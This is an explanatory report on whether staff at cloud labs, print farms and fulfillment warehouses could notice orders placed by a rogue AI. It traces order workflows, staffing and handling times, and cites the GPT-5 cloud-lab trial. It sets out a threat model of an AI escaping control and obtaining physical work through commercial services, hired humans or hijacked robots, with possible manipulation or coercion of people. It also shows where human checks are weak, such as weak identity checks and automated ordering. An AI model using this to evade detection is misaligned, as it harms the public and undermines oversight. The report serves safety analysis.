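# Human staff in cloud labs, print farms and fulfillment services as an unplanned check on rogue AI

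## The services, the people in them and the argument

Cloud laboratories, 3D-printing farms and fulfillment warehouses sell physical work online. A customer submits an experimental protocol, a design file or a shipping order, pays, and some days later has a data set, a part or a delivered parcel. The companies advertise automation, but people still load samples, clear printers, inspect parts and pack boxes. These workers matter to the study of rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organization responsible for it. Such a system has no body, so it would need somebody else to do its physical work. Staff who handled the job might notice something strange about it, even though nobody had asked them to look.

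### One order, from upload to doorstep

*My 3D model has been uploaded*, an undated page from the Belgian print service i.materialise, describes what happens to an order such as a small polyamide (nylon) bracket, dyed red. The customer uploads a model, picks a material and a finish, and gets a price at once. Software then checks whether the shape can be printed by testing that the walls are thick enough and the surfaces join without gaps. It repairs some faults automatically. If a fault remains, a member of the customer support team reviews the model and can pass it, ask the customer to accept a risk such as a fragile wall, or cancel the order with an explanation and a refund.

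Someone on the production team then chooses the bracket's orientation, which affects its strength and surface, places it in a job file that usually holds other parts as well, and slices the job into layers. One of more than 100 printers runs for anywhere from a couple of hours to two days or longer. A worker then removes the bracket from the build and clears off the loose powder. The bracket goes into a tumbler of pebbles for smoothing and then into a bath of red pigment. An inspector looks at the finished part and double-checks the basic measurements, a packer puts the whole order in one package, and a UPS driver delivers it.

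A touch is one occasion when a worker handles or looks at an order. The red bracket gets roughly seven touches before the driver arrives (preparation, unloading, cleaning, smoothing, dyeing, inspection and packing), or eight if support staff had to examine the file. This count assumes a person at every station. i.materialise does not say how many people share the work, and one worker may well do several of these jobs.

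According to i-solids' *3D Printing Order Workflow & Frequently Asked Questions*, the company's manufacturing team reviews every file by hand before asking for payment, but only for manufacturability. The company warns that its staff "may not be familiar with the design or application." Its inspectors later check surface quality, mechanical performance and dimensions, and FedEx collects the parcels. Materialise promises a "basic visual inspection" for standard online orders in its *Online 3D Printing Services*. Several people therefore look at the bracket, nearly all of them to check its quality, but no job described in these accounts includes asking what it is for.

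### The three kinds of service

A print farm is a business that runs many 3D printers to make parts from files that customers upload. i.materialise, for example, has 100-odd machines. A fulfillment service stores, packs and ships goods for other sellers. A small online shop might send its stock there in bulk and have the warehouse staff box each item when a buyer orders it.

A cloud lab is a laboratory whose customers specify experiments in software and never visit, while machines and on-site staff carry the experiments out. Some definitions don't mention the staff. Arias and Taylor, in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, define a cloud lab as an automated laboratory in which researchers program and conduct physical experiments remotely. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a paper on export controls, notes that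 no generally accepted definition exists and uses both "fully automated" and "fully (or mostly) automated". The second phrase is more accurate, since technicians still do what the robots cannot, as Ireland (2022) reported in *What are Cloud Labs?*

Ordering from a cloud lab involves more conversation than ordering a manufactured part. Brockmann and colleagues describe the usual process. The customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. The samples come from the customer or the lab's own stock, and the results come back as data and sometimes as a physical product. In practice, the provider's staff help to get the protocol running. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, quotes the biosecurity researcher Tessa Alexanian, who says that customers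 starting with a cloud lab "establish a client relationship" more than they open an account. The same post counts only a handful of commercial providers, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks. It mentions that the research institute RAND counted 15 organizations in 2025, but classes most of those as in-house platforms closed to outside customers.

### Why a rogue AI would need to buy physical work

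*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a single person releasing a capable agent without safeguards would be enough to produce a rogue AI, but concedes that early stunts of this kind, such as ChaosGPT, an agent whose user had told it to cause harm, came to nothing. A system might also escape its developer's control without anyone intending it. Either way, it would run on chips that people manufacture, power and repair.

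In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed a milestone for the end of this dependence, which she called a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. She wrote that today's systems clearly lack the capabilities for that. She also wrote that AI systems might reach the milestone partly by manipulating or coercing people, and that they could conceivably take control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Paying people to do this work would be milder than manipulating or coercing them.

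In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an undated conversation, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long the dependence will last. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He argues that robots break down, repairs cost money, human hands are hard to copy, and factories take time to build. He is closer to Cotra on a weaker milestone. He accepts that willing people with cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost, though he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, where Cotra had suggested thousands. Both therefore expect a period in which AI is very capable but still needs people for physical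 work.

### The argument in steps

The case for taking service workers seriously as a safeguard runs as follows.

1. A rogue AI whose plans require a physical object, a laboratory result or a delivery needs services that make, test or ship things to order.
2. Those services need people on site.
3. Some of those people may notice that a customer or an order is strange.
4. Automation is taking people out of the services.
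5. The world therefore loses a check on rogue AI, one that nobody designed and that nobody decided to give up.

The claim that a rogue AI needs these services is too strong, because there are other ways to get physical work done. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent can hire people through labor platforms such as Upwork to do whatever a human body can do. A marketplace called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 for that purpose. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries within two weeks. That figure is the platform's own, and it counts registrations rather than people who found work. The tasks that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* found there were mostly errands, such as taking a photograph, attending a meeting or tasting a food product. A person who does errands does not normally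 own an industrial printer or a cell-culture room, so direct hiring can replace the services for only some kinds of work. Like the services' staff, a person hired directly might notice something suspicious, but would have no supervisor or compliance office to tell.

*Superintelligence Strategy* raises the possibility that an AI could break into robots and operate them directly, without buying anything. That would work only if there were enough useful robots to take over, which Lee doubts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a robotic body as one of several channels of influence, alongside software, communication networks, organizations and human operators. The first step in the list is therefore too strong as stated. Ordering from a commercial service is one route among several, and an attractive one when the work needs expensive equipment.

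It is easier to accept that the services need people. Lee argues that for most tasks a simple machine already does most of the work more cheaply than a humanoid robot could, as long as a human sets the box of parts beside it. Businesses then have little reason to automate the last step. How far they have automated anyway can be judged by their lights-out operation, meaning production that runs for a stated period with nobody on the floor. The length of that period matters because an advertisement may call a service "automated" whether it can run without staff for a night or for a month.

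The argument depends mostly on how often workers notice something wrong, which the third step leaves open with the word "may". Automation removes almost no protection if they almost never notice anything, but if they notice fairly often, a company that replaces a packer with a machine also removes a safeguard that doesn't appear in its accounts. The final step also assumes that nothing else replaces this safeguard, though deliberate checks could improve while the number of workers falls.

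### Noticing by accident and checking on purpose

An unwitting checkpoint is a worker who has a chance to notice misuse while doing their ordinary job, though nobody assigned them that duty. Screening is a deliberate check of a customer or an order by software or compliance staff. The inspector who measures the red bracket checks it deliberately, but for defects, and is therefore an unwitting checkpoint for misuse.

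A 2024 US federal framework has providers of synthetic DNA screen orders for sequences of concern and assess whether the customer is legitimate, as the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains. (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, states that agencies will revise or replace the framework under a May 2025 executive order.) European law goes further for chemicals that can be used to make explosives. According to a European Parliament summary, a business selling a restricted precursor to a professional user must ask at every transaction for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use, and must keep the answers for 18 months. The clerk who asks these questions is carrying out an assigned duty, so this check is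 planned.

Some workers fall between those whose duty is to screen customers and those who become suspicious only in the course of other work. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, calls industry a "front line of defense" and publishes a list of red flags for companies. Its training slides, BIS's *know your customer resources*, tell companies not to "self-blind" and add that employees need to know how to handle a red flag. A shipping clerk with that training has at least part of a duty to screen. The scientists at a cloud lab are harder to place. According to *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, providers ask customers about their protocols and end goals. A scientist may ask because a compliance rule requires it, which is screening, or because the protocol will not run until somebody understands it, in which case any suspicion is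 a by-product of the work. The difference matters once machines replace these workers, because a company can build a written checklist into software but cannot easily transfer a check it never knew its workers were performing.

Staff might also notice either an anomalous customer or an anomalous order. An anomalous customer is one whose identity, behavior or stated purpose does not fit the order. BIS gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, though neither the bakery nor the lasers would be unusual alone. Other red flags on the BIS list include a buyer who is reluctant to discuss the end use, or one who does not know how the product performs but still wants it. An anomalous order has odd content regardless of who placed it, such as a DNA order that contains a sequence from a dangerous pathogen.

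A worker brushing powder off a 3D-printed bracket can see the object but may know nothing about the buyer, whereas a support agent answering an email can read the buyer's own words. Several of the BIS red flags can appear only in a conversation with the buyer, and a purchase through a web form may not involve one. Whether a rogue AI would stand out as a customer, through its orders, or not at all therefore depends partly on which employees deal with customers and which handle only objects.

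### Four conditions

A worker can't stop anything unless they see a telling sign, recognize it as odd and report it, and somebody then acts on the report.

Whether a worker sees anything revealing depends on the job, which may show them a customer's name or only a job number, a whole assembly or a single part, a labeled reagent or a sealed plate. Finding out what workers see requires observing the services in operation. Company documents such as the i-solids page are a start, but companies write them to inform customers, not to describe daily work.

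Experiments and field measurements can show how well staff recognize misuse, which depends on their attention and knowledge. Research on visual search has found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Misuse by a rogue AI would presumably be very rare among the orders that pass through a warehouse, so a test in which half the items are suspicious would overstate how often staff catch it. Trials in which AI agents deal with real workers and suppliers provide evidence that older studies cannot, because a person who has learned to spot a human swindler may or may not spot a machine.

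Reporting takes the form of a staff referral, in which a worker reports a suspicion to a supervisor, a compliance office or the police. Case reports are the best source on this condition, and they also cover the last one because they record what the supervisor or the police did next. A case usually enters the record because somebody spoke up or harm followed. If a worker dismissed a suspicion and no harm followed, there is usually no record of it. Case reports can therefore show that all four conditions sometimes hold together, and which one failed when they did not, but they are weak evidence of how often either happens.

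Labor figures help estimate how many workers remain and how many times they handle an order, and so how many chances someone has to notice it. A simple probability model then has to combine the number of times an order is handled with the odds that each condition is met. Extra handling adds little protection if the same condition fails every time, as when seven people handle the bracket but none of them knows whom to tell.

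## What staff do and see in cloud laboratories

Staff in a cloud lab see different parts of the same job, so what each person could notice depends on the stage at which they handle it. Someone who signs up a new customer may hear all about the research but never see a sample, while the operator who loads the sample may never learn who sent it or why.

### An experiment from contract to parcel

Brockmann and colleagues divide the use of a cloud lab into contracting and preparation, the run itself, and the retrieval of results and products. One customer is a group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh that designs DNA strands which fold themselves into tiny structures. In 2024, two of its members, Arias and Taylor, described moving the repetitive part of this work to Emerald Cloud Lab.

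At the contracting step, a customer usually deals with sales staff and with scientists who help fit the experiment to the lab's software and instruments. These employees know more about the customer than anyone else in the company, because they have the customer's profile and normally hear something about the research when the customer finds out whether the lab can do it. Emerald's gel equipment did not accept Arias and Taylor's custom buffers, and some of their heating programs caused trouble. Emerald changed several software functions for them, so someone there must have learned a fair amount about what a DNA nanostructure requires.

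When the samples arrive at the lab, an operator opens the package, reads the label and puts the tubes into the inventory. Tubes of dissolved DNA look much alike, so the operator has to rely on the label and the software record to know what is inside. The lab keeps its own stock of common buffers and chemicals, so there may be no package for these.

During the run, Emerald's software turns the customer's code into instructions and schedules each step according to which instruments and reagents are available. Arias and Taylor call this a hybrid model, in which people do the steps that have no automated alternative and connect machines that cannot work together. Since the software schedules many jobs at once, an operator probably handles parts of many experiments and seldom follows one from start to finish. The customer can often use the software to watch the data in near-real time and adjust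 the experiment.

When the run ends, the data go automatically to online storage that only authorized users can open. No employee has to look at the data. Staff pack a parcel only if the customer wants material back, as Arias and Taylor did because Emerald lacked the microscopes they needed. The packer can see the delivery address, and if it is foreign, the company has to consider whether the shipment needs an export license. According to Brockmann and colleagues, an automated lab also records every action it takes. This record would help an investigator afterwards, but only once someone had a reason to open it.

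Employees see more of an experiment when it goes wrong. Arias and Taylor lost valuable samples to software faults and mishandling by operators, and had to work closely with Emerald's troubleshooting teams. A troubleshooter may look at the code, samples and results together, and can discuss them with the customer. Nobody has a reason to do this when a run goes smoothly. Even together, the customers and Emerald's staff often could not tell whether the science, a machine or a person had caused a failure, and could only repeat the experiment and hope it worked. Diagnosing a spoiled sample is a different task from recognizing misuse, but both require someone to work out what happened on the bench.

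Arias and Taylor also missed being able to make the small checks that scientists make, often unconsciously, while doing an experiment themselves. These checks depend on knowing roughly what should happen next. Operators who follow written instructions have much less to compare the experiment with.

### The operators

In 2022 a reporter toured Emerald's lab near San Francisco through the camera of a remote-controlled robot and saw no scientists on the floor. A few staff in blue coats followed instructions on the screens of their trolleys and kept more than 100 instruments supplied with reagents and samples. They also did what the robots could not, such as lifting large containers of liquid and unwrapping mailed samples. Most of them had worked for Amazon. Emerald had first given the job to scientists and lab technicians, who had too little to do and found it stifling. The company considered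 the former Amazon employees an improvement, and its chief executive said they earned twice their old pay.

Emerald found that it had a commercial reason to prefer staff hired for speed and accuracy. This was a sensible way to staff the lab, but it probably weakened the unplanned check. A biologist loading a plate might look at the list of reagents and wonder what the customer was making, but someone hired for speed and accuracy is less likely to.

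In a later advertisement for jobs in Austin, Texas, *Laboratory Operator I, II, & III*, which had expired by March 2025, Emerald Cloud Lab offered $18 to $24 an hour for 12.5-hour day or night shifts. It wanted people who were comfortable in production, fulfillment or manufacturing work and could follow detailed written instructions with little supervision. It preferred one to three years of experience in a laboratory or a regulated factory but did not require it. Most recruits would start on contract, but applicants with two years of relevant experience or a relevant degree could be considered for permanent jobs immediately, so some operators may well understand the science.

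Emerald Cloud Lab's *Laboratory Operator I, II, & III (CMU Cloud Lab)*, which had also expired by March 2025, listed slightly lower pay, at $18 to $22 an hour. The advertisement was for the lab the company built with Carnegie Mellon, and it describes the division of labor more fully. Robots carry out "all scientifically relevant aspects" of an experiment, while the operations team receives inventory, sets up and maintains instruments, and clears the queue of customer and internal experiments.

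In both advertisements, Emerald asks for close attention to detail, which might help someone notice a strange order. Neither mentions checking customers or reporting a worrying experiment, though operators must follow company policies, which may cover reporting. Temporary workers near the end of a 12.5-hour shift may be reluctant to question an instruction, but this is a guess about people in general, and nobody has shown that it applies to Emerald's staff.

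In 2022, Carnegie Mellon planned to staff its cloud lab with half a dozen technicians and no resident scientists, and to run it 24 hours a day. Arias and Taylor expected the lab to open in spring 2024, and Emerald Cloud Lab later described it as a round-the-clock facility with more than 200 instruments. If the plan meant six technicians in all, each working three or four of the advertised shifts a week, only one or two would be on the floor at any time. Each would handle a large share of the lab's experiments while knowing little about any of them. The advertisement does not list how many people the lab employs.

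### What people did in the GPT-5 trial

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a February 2026 preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, documents a case in which an AI system designed experiments and a cloud lab carried them out. OpenAI connected its language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud lab in Boston to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces protein in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without growing living cells for each batch. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has made.

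GPT-5 wrote each experiment as a file describing a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 different mixtures in four copies each, along with standards and controls. Software checked that the lab could physically carry out each design, for instance that the reagents were available and the volumes were allowed. Some designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's staff had already written the protocols that controlled the machines, so GPT-5 could change the mixtures but not the procedure. Robot arms and a track moved the plates between instruments that dispensed the liquids, incubated the reactions (generally for 20 hours) and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analyzed the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next batch.

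The trial had six rounds over six months, which Smith and colleagues number from 0 to 5.

| Round | Plates | Unique mixtures | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Started GPT-5 without earlier results; altered stock solutions when copies of the same mixture disagreed |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Returned the first results; bought reagents that GPT-5 suggested, for later rounds |
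| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Offered some of the new reagents; afterwards changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, fuller data and a paper on the best known recipe |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Kept a similar approach |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Scored GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that human experts had written |

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the previous best of $698, which Olsen and colleagues had published in 2025. The yield per liter rose by 27 percent. It is hard to say how much of this GPT-5 achieved by itself. The largest improvement came in round 3, when the model received new tools and the Olsen paper but also had better DNA and cell extract to work with. The $422 figure also comes from reactions that people ran by hand in 2-milliliter tubes. In the small wells that the robots used, the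 same recipe produced 0.29 grams per liter, not far above the roughly 0.25 grams of the earlier recipe.

Smith and colleagues report that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables. In their list of contributions, seven people made the DNA template, eight prepared batches of cell extract, five mixed the stock solutions and two made the purified protein used as a measuring standard. Eight prepared, loaded and unloaded materials and did the manual experiments. Counting each person once, 27 of the 52 authors handled physical material. An outside company produced the DNA in bulk. Six people monitored the lab remotely, and others dealt with software problems.

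Staff had to load at least 960 plates for the 480 designs, because every plate of reactions had its own source plate of ingredients. They may have loaded many at a time, and the preprint does not report how often anyone examined a plate closely.

Staff also had to respond to GPT-5's reports. In the first round, GPT-5 recorded in its notebook entries that copies of the same mixture gave widely different results. Ginkgo's staff tested by hand whether the stock solutions formed solids and whether the dispenser could handle them. They then diluted three of the solutions, replaced one carbohydrate with a shorter-chain version and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline. GPT-5 also requested so many ingredients that were not on its list that the team had it rank them. Staff bought those they could find for sale, which excluded most of the enzymes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein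 synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that improving protocols and handling reagents required human oversight. A newer model might have designed better plates, but it would still have needed someone to buy the ingredients and load them onto the machines.

Someone who buys an ingredient at an AI's suggestion has an obvious chance to ask what it is for, but everyone in this trial already knew. The people who loaded the machines included some who had conceived the study and one who had written the protocols, so they understood the work far better than an Emerald operator would understand a customer's experiment. The trial therefore shows how many people an "autonomous" lab needed, but not how often ordinary staff would notice something wrong.

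Smith and colleagues report two small errors that they discovered after the plates had run. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override a fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the mixtures exceeded the specified 20 microliters. In another, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars, glucose and ribose. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a different account of what seems to be the first case. In that account, GPT-5 set the amount of water below zero, and Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem but ran the experiment anyway, at a slightly larger volume.

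The accounts are compatible if the technicians made a practical adjustment and the team only later classed the plate as a design flaw. In both accounts, nobody stopped the run, which was reasonable because a harmless mistake from a trusted partner was no cause for alarm. But this means a worker can see something impossible in an order and treat it as a technical problem to work around. The plate of sugars is the more discouraging example. It made no sense as a protein synthesis experiment, yet it passed the software check and ran to completion in a lab full of experts.

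#### Why the published totals differ

OpenAI reported 580 plates and more than 36,000 unique mixtures. Smith and colleagues give 480 plates and 29,527 unique mixtures in their results, but more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in their discussion, and they don't explain the difference. The six rounds total 480 plates. The other 100 or so may have been repeats, tests or follow-up experiments.

The preprint's figure of almost 150,000 data points fits the smaller number of plates, because 480 plates with 78 mixtures in four copies each give 149,760. Without the copies, the total is 37,440. The figure of 36,000 might therefore include mixtures that appeared on more than one plate, while 29,527 might count each mixture only once. This guess does not explain why the unique mixtures listed for the six rounds add up to 28,008. It is safest to say that GPT-5 designed 480 plates in the six rounds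 and that Ginkgo ran about 100 more during the project.

### Who questions a new customer

If the people on the floor know little about the customer, more depends on the staff who deal with customers. The March 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that counted only a handful of commercial cloud labs relies heavily on these staff. It argues that anyone who wanted a cloud lab to make a pathogen would face "awkward conversations" during the consultation required for a new protocol. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and a company charging that much will have few customers and probably knows them fairly well.

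The post was a reply to a podcast guest who had claimed there were dozens of cloud labs, "maybe a hundred". RAND's count of 15 organizations in April 2025 falls between the post's figure and the guest's. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The post leaves out private platforms and is tentative about counting companies such as Arctoris and Adaptyv Bio, which call themselves cloud labs but offer more specialized services. Brockmann and colleagues apply the term to any lab that offers modular automated lab work as a service, and they describe such labs first in the United States and Britain and then in China, Canada and Singapore.

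RAND's total is too high for this purpose because it includes private platforms, and a rogue AI that had to buy its experiments could not simply place an order with one. The specialized companies should stay in the count because they take outside work. That leaves more than the post's three main providers, but few enough that a small group of employees would receive most of the industry's inquiries.

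Brockmann and colleagues are less confident about what those employees would catch. They describe screening of requested experiments as limited, although some providers had started doing it after press coverage of the risks. They found few warning signs that a company could use beyond listed pathogens, toxins and chemical precursors, and they questioned how far a provider could verify a customer's claimed affiliation.

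These two views can be reconciled. A provider's scientist can judge whether a protocol makes sense for its stated purpose, but is much less able to judge whether the customer is telling the truth about themselves. The post is persuasive about a customer who does not understand the experiment. A capable AI system might understand it very well, in which case technical questions would reveal less and the customer's identity would matter more. Brockmann and colleagues consider the checks on identity weak.

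They recommend training for cloud-lab staff. Companies have a legal reason to want it, because helping to design an experiment may count as technical assistance that needs an export license. An application scientist who knows this has a reason to ask what the work is for, even when the protocol itself presents no difficulty.

Ordering has become less personal at Ginkgo Bioworks, one of the main providers. The company opened its cloud lab to researchers anywhere on March 2, 2026, and Scientific American reported that prices started at $39 a run. In its launch announcement, Ginkgo presented EstiMate, an AI agent that reads a protocol in ordinary language and immediately returns whether the company's more than 70 instruments can run it and at what price. By July 2026, the cloud lab had an interface for AI agents and an online catalog of services that included protein expression and purification.

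Kortix's *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, a third-party guide for AI agents, describes the first part of an order. The customer chooses a protocol, uploads the required inputs, gives an email address, accepts the terms and receives a feasibility report with a price. The guide is weak evidence of what Ginkgo does after that, and staff may well review the order before anything runs. Even so, a new customer now gets the first answer about feasibility and price from software, and would once have had to get it from a person. The long consultation described in the forum post still fits a contract at Emerald, but fits a $39 catalog order much less well.

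With a catalog, Ginkgo's scientists decide what a standard protocol will do before any customer orders it, much as they wrote the machine protocols before GPT-5 designed its plates. This limits what a customer can ask for, which is a protection. But it also means that two orders for the same protocol can look identical to the person loading the machine, even if one contains a sequence that a biologist would have questioned.

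## What staff do and see in print farms and fulfillment warehouses

Cloud lab operators mostly handle clear liquids in labeled tubes, while staff in print farms and warehouses handle solid objects. Anyone who has used a drill can recognize one on a conveyor belt. Whether staff would notice a strange order depends on how much of it reaches them and how long they handle it.

### A part's path through a print farm

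Some of the businesses that journalists call print farms print only their own products. John (2026), in *A teenager's 160-printer warehouse shows how 3D printing outgrew the hobby shop*, describes a 19-year-old in New York State who uses about 160 printers to make can coolers that he sells himself. The trade article *2026: The Year of the Low Cost Print Farm* lists others that make lamps and toys. A rogue AI could not send a design to such a business, so these farms matter here mainly as evidence of how much handwork printing takes. According to the trade article, farms with desktop printers have very little automation, and owners who expand tend to hire more people. A manager at the printer maker Bambu Lab told John that once a shop has five or more machines, "the bottleneck is your hands, not the printer."

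Farms that print for other people start by checking the customer's file. At i.materialise, a person sees only the models that software cannot pass or repair. At the original Shapeways, a print service with factories in New York and the Netherlands, engineers reviewed models after each order for printing problems that the software could not catch, according to *Getting Started*, a help page from before the company closed. An engineer doing this sees the whole part on a screen and can rotate it. Some technicians also work with the customer. The job in an older Loxo advertisement, *Additive Manufacturing Technician I*, combines editing models on screen with supporting customers through several versions of a design. A technician who does this will normally know what the part is for.

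In a small shop, the person who sets up the machines may also be able to talk to the customer. *Beneath the Layers*, a technician's undated account of more than three years in the trade, describes working at MakeXYZ, which had over 30 printers. Each morning the technician checked the printers for failed prints and low spools of filament, then often opened a web page that showed the parts on order and let staff chat with the customers. The technician also cleaned, packed and shipped the parts. One worker could therefore see the design and the finished part, message the customer, and presumably see the shipping address. The worker was not told what the parts were for, but could have asked in the chat. MakeXYZ has since closed its own shop and passes its jobs to outside printer owners.

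Larger services divide this work among staff, and the worker who empties a printer usually finds a mixture of parts. Staff blast parts made from powder with fine beads. They wash resin parts in alcohol, cure them, and remove the supports that held them up during printing. The cleaner has to reach every surface, so they probably see the part more closely than anyone else does, but they see only that part, which may belong to something larger.

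Someone then has to work out which part is which. A single production run can contain hundreds of different components, and IO+'s *3iD automates the bottleneck after 3D printing* (2026) describes identifying them by hand as surprisingly common. Of all the production jobs, this is the one where workers come closest to asking what a part is, though the answer they need is an order number. 3iD, a Belgian print service, is automating this job. According to 3D Printing Industry's *3iD Printing Bets on Automated Post-Processing to Scale Production Volumes*, its new line feeds up to 720 parts an hour, or one every five seconds, and recognizes each by its shape. The supplier, which has an interest in the comparison, claims that feeding parts by hand can take up to ten times as long, which would be up to 50 seconds a part.

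Neither *Beneath the Layers* nor the job advertisements give a time per part, but the technician's account of printing "tens of thousands" of components and inspecting every one by hand allows a rough estimate. If that means 30,000 parts over three years of 250 working days each, the technician printed 40 a day, or one for every 12 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Most of that time went on machines and cleaning, but even if inspection took only a tenth of the shift, each part got more than a minute.

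Work at a large service may go much faster. Fabbaloo's *Behind The Scenes At Shapeways* (2020) reported that the company processed over 10,000 parts a day, many of them unique, with about 80 machines and more than 70 outside partners. The article does not give the number of staff, so we cannot tell how long someone handled each part.

The packer sees all the items in a finished order together. According to an advertisement from Mark-One Solutions, one technician handles everything from restarting failed jobs to inspection, labeling and shipping. But the shipping label may not show who placed the order. Fabbaloo's *Slant 3D Expands On-Demand 3D Printing Service with New Funding* (2025) explains that Slant 3D, a print service in Idaho, lets online shops send it their orders automatically and ships the parts straight to the shops' customers. The label then names the shop's customer rather than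 the shop that holds the account.

### Checking the part against the drawing

A quality inspector checks the part against the customer's design and rejects it for defects such as a warped edge or a wrong dimension. An accurate copy passes, whatever the customer means to do with it. A bracket on its own could have thousands of uses, so to judge its purpose the inspector would need to know more, such as the customer's line of business, the rest of the assembly or a stated use.

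Some quality checks do not involve the customer's part. Shapeways described printing a standard test piece in a fixed position with every job and measuring it afterwards. If the test piece was inaccurate, the machine might need calibrating. This is a good way to find a badly adjusted laser, but staff learn nothing from it about the objects printed beside the test piece.

The same company also made knee braces for patients recovering from surgery, and for this job the staff had to understand what the product was for. The design had a weak point, so they oriented the brace in the printer to suit it and flexed each brace by hand afterwards. Shapeways also had a group that helped customers choose a material, and its head of operations said that quality management began with finding out what the customer wanted to achieve.

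To make a part well, staff may have reason to ask what it is for, especially if it must bear a load or touch a patient. They don't need to check whether the answer is true, but they might notice if it made no sense. An engineer who is told that a part is a knee brace, and sees that it could not fit a knee, has found the kind of mismatch that defines an anomalous customer.

Less specialized staff would find this harder. MIT Orbit's *3D Print Production Associate* advertises a job cleaning, inspecting and packing parts, with no 3D printing experience required. Recruits rotate through several stations, so they may at least learn what a normal day's orders look like. AMS, another employer, asks its technicians to report "any issues or anomalies" in print jobs to a manager. The context suggests this means printing faults, but a worker with that instruction also knows whom to tell about a part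 that seems wrong in some other way.

### An item's path through a warehouse

Most of the detailed evidence about warehouses is about Amazon, which ships goods for other sellers as well as its own. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), Cheon and Erickson interviewed 16 workers from 16 Amazon fulfillment centers and studied workers' online forums between 2020 and 2022. Amazon restricts access to its buildings, so they relied on workers' accounts.

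At receiving, staff unload stock and scan it into the inventory. They may see many copies of one product and a supplier's label, but there is usually no buyer yet. The same is true of stowing, or shelving. In a National Safety Council description of Amazon's robotic centers, a robot brings a tall set of shelves to a worker, who takes an item from a tote, scans it and puts it on a shelf.

In some warehouses, a robot brings shelves to a picker after a customer buys an item. In a 2019 account in Sojourners, a picker described taking each item from the bin shown on a screen, putting it in a tote and moving to the next. In warehouses without these robots, pickers walk to the shelves. *New Heuristics for Large-Scale Joint Order Selection, Allocation, Batching, and Picking* (2026) states that pickers spend about half their time traveling and that most warehouses still pick by hand, though it relies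 on a 2019 source for the second claim.

Managers reduce walking by combining many customers' orders into one list and giving each worker a zone of the building. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), an encyclopedic article on the field, describes these methods as batching and zoning. A picker may carry one item from each of a dozen orders while a colleague elsewhere collects the rest, so neither can see what any one customer is buying.

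Packers in fulfillment warehouses can see what goes into each order, but they may have little time to look at it. A former packer near St. Louis described her work to the HELP Committee, which handles labor issues in the US Senate. When an order appeared on her screen, she taped a box together, fetched the goods, scanned every item, added bubble wrap, then closed and labeled the box. She had 37 seconds to do this, whether the box held one item or 30. With 30 items, she would have had little more than a second for each, even if she had spent no time on the box. She did not say whether the label carried the customer's name or only a code.

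The worker who loads the carrier's truck handles a closed box and knows its weight, size and label, but not its contents. A returns clerk opens the box and normally checks the goods against the original order to decide whether they can be resold. The clerk sees more than a picker does, sometimes including signs of how the buyer used the product, but only after the buyer has had the goods and only if the buyer sends them back.

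### How many seconds an item gets

The committee collected its targets in the table mostly from interviews in late 2023, while investigating injuries at Amazon. Amazon has said it does not require employees to meet specific speeds. The committee called this false and published a worker's photograph of a whiteboard showing hourly targets. The table also includes targets that Cheon and Erickson found in the forums, as well as two measured rates. One is a packer's speed over a morning, from a manager's message. The other comes from Amazon's test of stowing and picking robots, in which people averaged 243 units an hour and the robots 224, according to TechRadar's *Amazon warehouse robots don't quite rival human workers... yet*.

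| Task | Units per hour | Seconds per unit | Source and kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowing | 220–350 | 10–16 | Senate HELP Committee, targets |
| Picking at a robot station | 350–450 | 8–10 | Senate HELP Committee, targets |
| Picking, new recruits | Over 200 | Under 18 | Cheon and Erickson, target |
| Picking, peak season | 420 | 9 | Cheon and Erickson, target |
| Packing boxes | 80–250 | 14–45 | Senate HELP Committee, targets |
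| Sealing small packages by machine | 500–600 | 6–7 | Senate HELP Committee, targets |
| Packing boxes, one worker's morning | 263 | 14 | Senate HELP Committee, measured |
| People in the robot test | 243 | 15 | TechRadar, measured |

Judging by the measured rates, workers may more typically spend 15 seconds on each item than the eight seconds that the fastest picking target allows. Either way, they spend most of that time finding, scanning and moving the item.

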